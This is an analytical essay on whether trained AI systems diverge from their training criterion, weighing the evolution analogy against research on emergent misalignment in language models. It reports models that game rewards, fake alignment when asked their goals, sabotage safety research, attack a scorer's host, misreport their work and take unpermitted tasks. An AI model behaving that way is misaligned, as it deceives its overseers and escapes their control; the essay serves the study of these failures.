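Pope himself accepts that one-level learning can produce learners that don't pursue their reward. In his 2022 post, he says that people are misaligned with the reward that trains their brains, because in a new environment they keep acting on values they acquired in the old one. His example is the button described earlier, which most people would refuse to press because it kills a relative.

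Pope still finds the human case fairly reassuring, because people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs won't want a future without dogs. He doesn't think such a person would be likely to wipe dogs out if given enormous power, although he is less sure that this holds for everyone, since some people would recklessly alter their own minds.

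We approve of the person who refuses the button because we agree that the relative matters more than the reward. If the reward had represented what an AI's developers wanted, the same refusal would be a failure, and one that is hard to correct, because training can't reward an action the learner never takes. Whether it is good for a learner to keep its values depends on whether they were good when it acquired them.

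Both camps therefore accept that a learner with one level can end up pursuing something other than its reward. They disagree about how far its goals are likely to stray and how much harm this would do. An agent that runs past a coin does no harm, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater ability may not help. Suppose a system plans by using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good they are. Better predictions will make it more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if its judgements are biased, they will also make it better at achieving the wrong thing.

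We can learn little from the game experiments about how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail. CoinRun from 2021 is still the standard illustration, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that a correctly specified goal isn't enough. Shah and colleagues suggest a more informative experiment in which researchers change many features that stay fixed in training, one at a time, and measure what fraction of the changes make a model pursue the wrong goal. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the fraction rises or falls as models become more capable.

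## What language models show about how easily misalignment arises

The agents in the game experiments picked up simple wrong goals, such as running to the right. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone fine-tunes it, so it has many more ways to generalise from a new set of examples. Since 2025, researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

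### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning. The model wrote insecure code, as trained, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

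Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tried other kinds of bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked them 44 other questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the replies, counting those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

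Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues got a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became misaligned in areas the grader never covered, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full written answer. They suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

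In all these cases, people trained the model on bad examples or rewarded bad answers, so none of them shows a good criterion leading to a bad goal. The usual test for inner misalignment is also inconclusive, because it isn't obvious how to extend a loss for copying insecure code to questions about ruling the world. The experiments are more useful as evidence about inductive bias, because the model could have learned to give bad advice only about cars but learned something much broader.

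### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the two solutions directly. They showed that a model can learn to misbehave only in the field it trains on, if researchers add a second term to the loss:

total loss = L(θ) + λ·KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how much that counts. Training with this term gave Soligo and colleagues a narrow solution to compare with the general one. The general solution reached a lower loss, withstood disturbances better, and had more effect on the model's behaviour when processing text like that used in pretraining. They also note that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which counts against the suggestion that developers have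 become good at guessing how a network will generalise.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered the effect, explained it to Qureshi (2026) in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He thinks a language model plays the character of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes which character it plays. Human writing contains many people who are malicious in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python code.

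A rough calculation shows what this explanation requires. Suppose the model starts out treating a generally malicious character as 1,000 times as likely as one who is malicious only about Python. If both would write the insecure code equally often, the training examples don't favour either, and the ratio stays at 1,000. But if the narrow character predicted each example just 1% better, then after 700 examples its advantage would be

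1.01⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 1,060

and it would have caught up, with 5,300 examples still to go. So it isn't enough for malicious characters to be common. The general character must also fit the examples about as well as the narrow one, which agrees with the finding that the general solution has the lower loss. Gradient descent doesn't update probabilities in exactly this way, so the numbers are only an illustration.

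Wang and colleagues found evidence for such characters inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the chains of thought of some of the o3-mini models.

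Other work suggests that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether training could find a better-aligned solution that fitted the narrow data equally well. They found no strong example, though they may not have reached substantially different solutions. In their tests, the original model's internal activity on a question also helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, and these predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to a structure the model has before fine-tuning.

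Misalignment can arise even without bad examples in the training data. Evans described an experiment in which his team fine-tuned a model on 90 answers about things like favourite soups and composers. Each answer was harmless and could have come from many people, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all. But together they matched Hitler, and the model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

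These results give some support to each side. The models learned a familiar human type rather than one of the countless strange goals in the many-functions argument, which supports Pope's view that counting possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces. His critic asked whether training's biases are good ones. The results show that they are not always good, because they draw on human writing and can lead to a villain as readily as to a helpful assistant. Evans expects that good behaviour trained in a narrow area would spread in a similar way, but he warns that people want one particular kind of good behaviour from an AI system, with very high reliability, and that there are many ways to be bad.

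### Whether restricted fine-tuning is to blame

Many of these experiments fine-tuned models with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the network's tables of parameters, with d rows and d columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank. With d = 5,000, changing W directly means adjusting 25 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 32 adjusts 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000, or about 1.3% as many.

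Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspected that this restriction causes the problem. The correction may be too small to encode a new skill, such as writing subtly insecure code, so training might more easily strengthen a malicious personality the model already contains. If so, very low ranks should change little, middle ranks should cause the most misalignment, and high ranks should let the model learn the narrow skill instead.

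Cundy, a researcher at FAR.AI, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. If restricted fine-tuning fully explained the misalignment, the narrow view would be much better supported, because developers' main training runs usually change all the parameters.

But the evidence for this is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, where the explanation predicts it should disappear. Models that had learned the coding task better tended to answer ordinary questions with snippets of code. The grader usually marked these as incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as misaligned, which would lower the measured rate at high ranks even if the models were no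 better aligned. Cundy also had to store the model's numbers less precisely at ranks above 192 to fit the model in memory, so rank wasn't the only thing that changed.

The low end of the range also suggests that rank isn't the cause of emergent misalignment, though it may affect how strong the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, down to a single rank-1 correction.

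### When models learn to cheat

Developers may find a flawed reward harder to avoid than bad examples in their data, since nobody may notice the flaw until a model exploits it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from the company's production environments, where a model could earn the reward without solving the problem. The models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research.

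In one example Evans described from the study, a user asked the model about its goals. The model reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should say something they would like. It then told the user that it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. In the other example he described, the researchers gave the model real programming work on a safety project, and it tried to sabotage the project.

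MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the model's training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong, and the model's instructions included hints about how to cheat. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

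The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations run by an automated auditor, and two came from invented office scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In the other, it could frame a colleague. Five runs with the ordinary instructions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs whose instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" had scores very close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

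We can learn more about inner misalignment from this result than from the insecure code. The cheating comes from a badly chosen reward, since the tests rewarded it. But the tests didn't reward framing a colleague, so the original reward doesn't explain that behaviour. The rewording also shows that what a model learns depends on more than the reward and the cheating. Both groups trained on the same problems with the same reward and learned to cheat, yet only one became broadly misaligned. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant cheats, and the instructions changed what they learned.

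Of the experiments so far, this one supports the broad view most, because developers do make such mistakes by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks during a single training run. Some tasks had revealed their answers, and others had lacked a problem statement. But the support is limited, because the Llama models had hints about cheating and because a change of wording prevented the wider harm.

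It is also unclear how reliably the rewording works. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), in which it had no measurable benefit. They also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to praise reward hacking and defend it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the five ordinary runs. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs ranking highest among the nine would have been 1/126, or about 0.008.

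In a further test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did lead the cheating models to adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinions were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it.

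OpenAI's own experiment on cheating had a milder result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Whether cheating generalises can therefore depend on which behaviour researchers measure.

### How much depends on the data and the test

Developers wouldn't knowingly use most of the data in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% was bad. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text produced broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35% after training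 on bad data, while good data rarely had this effect.

Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the grader or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate for the same answers. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type.

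Misalignment can look very easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code for 35 more steps on secure code, with four examples per step, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that advice was unrelated to code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that some apparent repairs of misalignment depend largely on the length of the training answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. These results come from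 one model, but they count against both camps' simpler claims, since misalignment and its repair both depended on superficial features of the data.

Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that remains after a repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They then asked the standard questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

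| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% misaligned | Below 2.1% |
| Code-like format, with 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-like format, with 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, recipes for fish contained poisonous ingredients and all other recipes were normal. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

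This is consistent with the explanation based on characters. Once the data contain good answers as well as bad ones, a character who is always malicious no longer fits them, but one who is malicious near the sea does. That explanation may also account for why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none with 90%. The good examples were secure code in Wang's study and conversations much like the test questions in Dubiński's. Good examples seem to protect a model from misalignment mainly in situations that resemble them.

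Further training on 10,000 good examples didn't fully fix models that had first been trained on insecure code. They could still be misaligned when a prompt resembled code. Similarly, after inoculation prompting, the training instruction, or even a sentence of similar form with the opposite meaning, could bring the misalignment back. This effect was weaker when models trained on answers they had written themselves, which is closer to how Anthropic used the technique.

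Like the CoinRun agents, these models behave well in tests but badly when the situation changes. They give only limited support to the view that inner misalignment arises under many conditions, because someone deliberately put the bad examples in their training data. But real training data are large and mixed, and if a developer included some bad examples by accident, the usual tests would not reveal the problem.

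### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten alignment failures besides emergent misalignment, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. The agents had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model with each method. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that noticeably reduced the model's general abilities.

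They scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would score 0.5. The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the best-ranked methods did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced almost all the failures in longer conversations with an automated auditor. When agents improved results on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise, so varied tests helped here much as varied levels did in CoinRun.

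In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. So much improvement from so little data favours the narrow view's prediction that ordinary training can correct a model's behaviour.

But the improvements were often partial. In sycophancy experiments that tested parts of the system, the complete versions closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' ideas also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

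Chen and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether a model's goals changed or only its responses to situations like those in the tests. They didn't check whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their method needs a benchmark for each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. This danger is greatest for the failures hardest to measure.

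Monitoring found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the cheating agents were running on a released model with full alignment training.

### Learned aims in the incidents of 2026

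In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account, in which the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged instead that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents had worked together, some of the problems were impossible, and the attack became part of the agents' research into the scoring system.

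We might expect a model to take an interest in the scorer if training has rewarded it for satisfying automatic checks. This interest could be a goal in its own right, or just a habit of treating the scorer as part of every task. Such a goal would be close to what the Anthropic model wrote about wanting reward. But at least one agent seems to have agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail, for the benefit of the group. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, though it would make sense if the agents had come to share a goal.

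The agents' words are also limited evidence. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them. No one has traced the agents' aims to particular parts of their training, either. The Decoder reports that METR, which has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions, wants independent investigations of this question. The attack is good evidence that capable models can pursue a score in ways nobody wanted, but until someone does that work, we can't tell whether the reward or the generalisation was at fault.

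In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to take on tasks it didn't have permission to do without asking first.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Training that rewarded finished work more than respect for limits could produce both changes, and the fault would then lie in the reward. But a model that had learned to pursue finishing tasks as a goal in itself might behave the same way, and OpenAI still had to investigate which part of the training was responsible.

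## How much weight the human case deserves

The experiments on language models are direct evidence about AI training. Human history is evidence only if some part of it resembles training, and people who cite the human case disagree about which part does.

### What in human history corresponds to training

Yudkowsky compares AI training with natural selection. Both are searches that score candidates on a criterion, and both produce something that acts for itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code engineers write to train a model, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's behaviour to the trained model's. In his comparison, no part of training corresponds to evolution, because engineers do the work that evolution did for humans.

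Byrnes argues partly from how people usually build things. Engineers who wanted a flying machine studied wings and air flow and tested their designs, rather than breeding machines over many generations. He also thinks automatic search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details like the shapes and colours of trucks. By contrast, one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but its principles are simple enough for people to work out. In 2021 Byrnes could add that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. DiscoRL's automatically learned rule has since weakened that point, but language models still learn by gradient descent, which people designed.

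Pope took a similar view in 2022 and estimated how much each kind of evidence should count when we predict how an AI's values will relate to its training criterion. He gave about 60% of the weight to how individual people acquire their values, about 4% to evolution, and about 36% to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and machine-learning results. He said he hadn't thought about the numbers very deeply, and he later moved a lot of the weight to machine-learning results.

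His main reason was that gradient descent changes the network directly, as lifetime learning changes the brain, whereas evolution works only through the genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts. He added that we can study billions of people, but humanity evolved only once. We can also observe human learning today and even experiment on it, he argued, while nobody can measure the selection pressures on our ancestors.

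The percentages measure how relevant the evidence is, not where values come from. One reader asked whether a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people, would be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope replied that the snake would probably learn very different values, because it would lack human reward circuitry.

That answer also limits the argument about billions of people. Nearly all of them share the same basic reward circuitry and kind of brain, so they are far from billions of independent tests. We can learn a lot from them about how experience shapes values under one system of rewards, but little about what a reward written by a software company would produce. Pope accepts that humans cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, but replies that evolution's single result covers even less.

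Byrnes has suggested another comparison, in which lifetime learning still corresponds to training but humans have a designer. In this hypothetical, an intelligent being called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses their innate drives for sensible reasons, such as pain to keep them from injury and a taste for sugar to get them to eat well. She tests the design on the savannah, makes some adjustments, and then leaves it to run.

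When Ev returns, she finds people who care about the position of Jupiter and explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev stands for AI developers who choose a reward, and the 100,000 years stand for a period when AI systems act and invent things without close supervision. Byrnes concludes that developers should expect surprises even if they design the reward carefully.

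| What corresponds to training | The training signal | What human history shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genetic fitness | People don't pursue fitness as such |
| Learning within a lifetime | Reward from the brain's own circuitry | People value much of what has rewarded them, but not reward itself |
| Lifetime learning, with drives that a designer chose | The same reward circuitry | People satisfy their drives in ways the designer would not have planned |

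The comparison with a designer avoids Pope's complaint about levels, because developers do choose rewards and then train learners on them. But it only redescribes the same history, so it adds no new evidence. Most of Ev's surprises also come from the gap between what she wanted and what she rewarded, so they are a warning about badly chosen rewards more than about inner misalignment. Unlike Ev, who left, developers can stay and correct problems if they notice them in time.

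It is also debatable how surprised Ev should have been. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist thinks that aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees, but says that sensible aliens could also predict that today's language models would come to care about things we have no words for. The optimist is more convincing here, because the pessimist gives no reason for the prediction about language models.

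### Pope's argument from causes

Pope accepts that evolution and AI development have some causes in common, but argues that the effect of a shared cause depends on what it combines with. For example, more optimisation produces more progress in both. In AI development this continues the existing trend, but in human evolution it combined with the arrival of culture to produce a sudden leap.

He gives a similar example about goals. If learners simply do what their training rewards, that would be fairly good news for AI. But the same rule would also lead modern people to behave very differently from their ancestors, because each human generation learns afresh. We would see the human outcome whether or not the rule was dangerous in AI training, so that outcome isn't evidence either way.

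In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. He thought that differences in causes weaken such arguments but seldom make them worthless as evidence. Pope answered that most pairs of facts really are unrelated, and that the dust on his pillow, for example, provides no evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons.

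The dust is a poor comparison, since Pope himself lists several lessons we can draw from evolution, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that retraining the same design on different data changes its behaviour. He regards these lessons as trivial or obvious, but we can't learn even trivial lessons about nuclear weapons from dust. Pope is more convincing when he says that we should trace each lesson through its causes instead of judging by overall similarity.

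Mowshowitz also complained that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as a reason to expect good outcomes. Pope defends this by arguing that brains share more of the relevant causes with AI systems than evolution does, so we can learn more about AI from brains. For example, brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, so designs that need less data must be possible.

We can also judge a comparison by what else it gets right. Defenders of the comparison with evolution point out that species can adapt too closely to one habitat, much as networks can fit their training data too closely. Species also lose abilities they no longer need, much as networks forget old tasks when they train on new ones. Critics reply that such parallels are easy to find afterwards, and that anyone who knows a little about neural networks can make better predictions without evolution. The comparison with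 brains has done better by this standard, since brains inspired convolutional networks, a successful design for processing images.

### The disagreement in numbers

Bayes' rule, which says how much an observation should change a belief, makes the disagreement easier to see. Let G be the claim that training has a general tendency to produce learners that diverge badly from their criterion, and let D be the observation that humans diverged from genetic fitness. Then

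P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / [P(D | G) × P(G) + P(D | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in G, and thinks that if G is true, human divergence was 99% likely. If divergence was 95% likely even without a general tendency, the calculation is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

If divergence was only 30% likely without a general tendency, it is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 0.77

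These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the two sides disagree about how likely human divergence was without a general tendency. Both agree that such a tendency would have made it likely. Writing about the sharp left turn, Pope said that Soares's argument requires the human leap to be almost impossible without general causes. Pope considers it almost certain even without them. He applies the same reasoning to human goals, since he thinks evolution's structure was enough to make them diverge from fitness.

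Mowshowitz replied with a thought experiment in which civilisation took millions of years to develop at a steady pace and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He wrote that it would be crazy if such a history didn't change our expectations about AI at all. He concluded that what actually happened must be evidence too.

We can test this reply with the same formula. The last column of the table shows how confident someone should have been in G if humans had turned out to pursue fitness.

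| Chance of divergence without a general tendency | Confidence in G, given that humans diverged | Confidence in G if humans had pursued fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 30% | 77% | 1% |

Mowshowitz is right about the imagined world in which humans pursue fitness. Even with a figure close to Pope's, that outcome should have lowered confidence in G from 50% to 17%. The actual outcome, that humans don't pursue fitness, raises it by only one point. The effects differ so much because, on these figures, humans had only a 3% chance of pursuing fitness, and a rare outcome can change a belief far more than an expected one. So the thought experiment shows that the human case is some evidence, but not that it is strong evidence. Pope said that a world where humans pursued fitness would break nearly all his models of how optimisation produces abilities, as one would expect if he considers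 it almost impossible.

Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human outcome was inevitable, there is no reason to cite it, and people should discuss its causes instead. He added that most people don't find those causes obvious until they have seen the result. That is a good reason to mention evolution when explaining the problem, but it doesn't make evolution better evidence for someone who already understands the causes.

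The disputed probability depends on what exactly we say humans did. If D means only that people don't value genetic fitness as an abstract idea, the probability should be very high, because our ancestors had no such idea for selection to work on. If D means that people have far fewer children than they could, it should be lower, since selection could have given us a stronger desire for children. But even a general tendency towards misalignment doesn't guarantee this larger divergence. If the probability of D is 60% rather than 99% with a general tendency, and 30% without one, confidence in G rises from 50% to 67%.

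We should also allow for the chance that Pope's explanation is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of it might put the probability of divergence at 99% if it is right and 30% if it is wrong. The average is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.85

and confidence in G then rises to 54%. To get a large shift from the human case, one has to doubt most of Pope's explanation, and his critics have mostly attacked his account of the leap in ability, which is the weaker part of it.

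### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

Some writers deny that humans diverged in any important way from what evolution selected for. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that what matters is genetic success, and that humans have had an extraordinary amount of it. He estimates that our genes have been more than 10,000 times as successful as those of a typical great ape species, and he thinks contraception is a minor flaw compared with that overall success.

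Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually broke the link between brains and reproduction, we should find traces of species that became intelligent, lost interest in having children and died out, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. Nobody has found any. But as one commenter pointed out, this could just mean that intelligence is rare, and that no other species reached the level where it could fail in this way.

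The main reply to Cannell is that he is using the wrong score. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and this can happen while the population shrinks. Suppose a fraction p of a species carries a selfish gene that harms everyone slightly. Animals without the gene leave 1 − 0.2p offspring each (counting one per parent as replacement), and carriers leave 10% more than that. Because carriers always do better than non-carriers, the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves

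1.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.88

offspring, so the population falls by 12% every generation. Selection has worked normally, but by Cannell's measure it has failed.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, which tends to remove such genes. His critic answered that most selection happens between genes within a species, and that one can make any search look successful by deciding afterwards that its target was whatever it found. The critic is right about the biology, but Cannell's measure is still of some interest, because people who fear AI mainly fear a catastrophe, and human intelligence so far hasn't been one for human genes.

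"So far" matters, however. Another commenter imagined a future in which people copy their minds onto computers and stop using DNA. In that future, evolution would have failed completely if its criterion was the number of DNA molecules, but it might have been very successful if the criterion was the number of copies of inherited information in any form. Everything that has happened up to now is consistent with both criteria. Cannell fairly objected that a disaster that hasn't happened isn't evidence that disasters are likely, but the lack of one doesn't settle which criterion to use.

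Katja Grace takes a similarly broad view of natural selection in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* Someone replying to that post pointed out that if humans count as aligned because they are good at surviving, the lesson for AI is that AI systems will eventually be good at surviving too. That gives us no reason to think they will do what we trained them to do. In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a commenter went further and said that we can never be misaligned with natural selection, because it is simply what happens. If so, being aligned with it is trivial and gives no reassurance about AI.

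### Whether evolution selected for fitness at all

A different objection is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and isn't itself what selection favours. Suppose someone breeds moths to be pale. The moths have a single colour gene with a light and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. The breeder starts with 36 light moths, 48 with one copy of each version and 16 dark ones. All the light moths look pale enough to breed, as do 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the results are

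| Version of the gene | Copies at the start | Copies passed on | Copies passed on per original copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 | 32.5 |

The light version has the higher fitness, even though the breeder selected for pale moths without thinking about fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds had eaten the moths that stood out. In nature the favoured colour also changes. Dark moths did better when soot darkened English cities, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner.

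On this view, evolution selected humans for many separate desires, such as wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to protect children, and for a way of balancing them, and people still have those desires. Limiting family size is an old practice. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer children than farmers, and some forager societies abandon or kill newborns. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. If selection for several competing desires worked this well, an AI trained consistently for one thing might stick to it even more reliably.

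One critic replied that the breeder and the birds select differently. The breeder picks a colour first and then makes sure that moths of that colour reproduce. In nature the environment comes first, and a colour spreads only because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what nature selects for than any colour, because they stay the same when the favoured colour changes.

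Another critic pointed to sperm banks. A man who donates often can have hundreds of children with almost no effort, yet hardly any men try. The reply was that sperm banks didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so selection couldn't have made men want to use them. That explains the behaviour, but it also supports the critic's point, because a learner whose drives fitted its old environment ignores a huge opportunity in a new one. The example does exaggerate how much fitness people are giving up. If every man donated, they would compete for the same limited number of mothers, and few could have hundreds of children.

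More seriously, this way of describing training can make almost any result look like a success. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents kept going to the corner after the cheese had moved. Pope finds this reassuringly consistent, because training had reinforced going to the corner. That consistency makes the agents easier to predict for someone who knows their training history in detail. But safety depends on whether agents do what their developers wanted, and these developers wanted them to find the cheese.

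Old drives can also lead to new behaviour. People eradicated smallpox out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which are all ancient drives, but no ancestral human had done anything like it. People who think our drives are stable reply that our ancestors would at least have understood why we did it, and probably approved. This is a good answer for humans, because we share those drives with our ancestors. But an AI's drives could be just as stable and still lead to behaviour that we would neither understand nor want.

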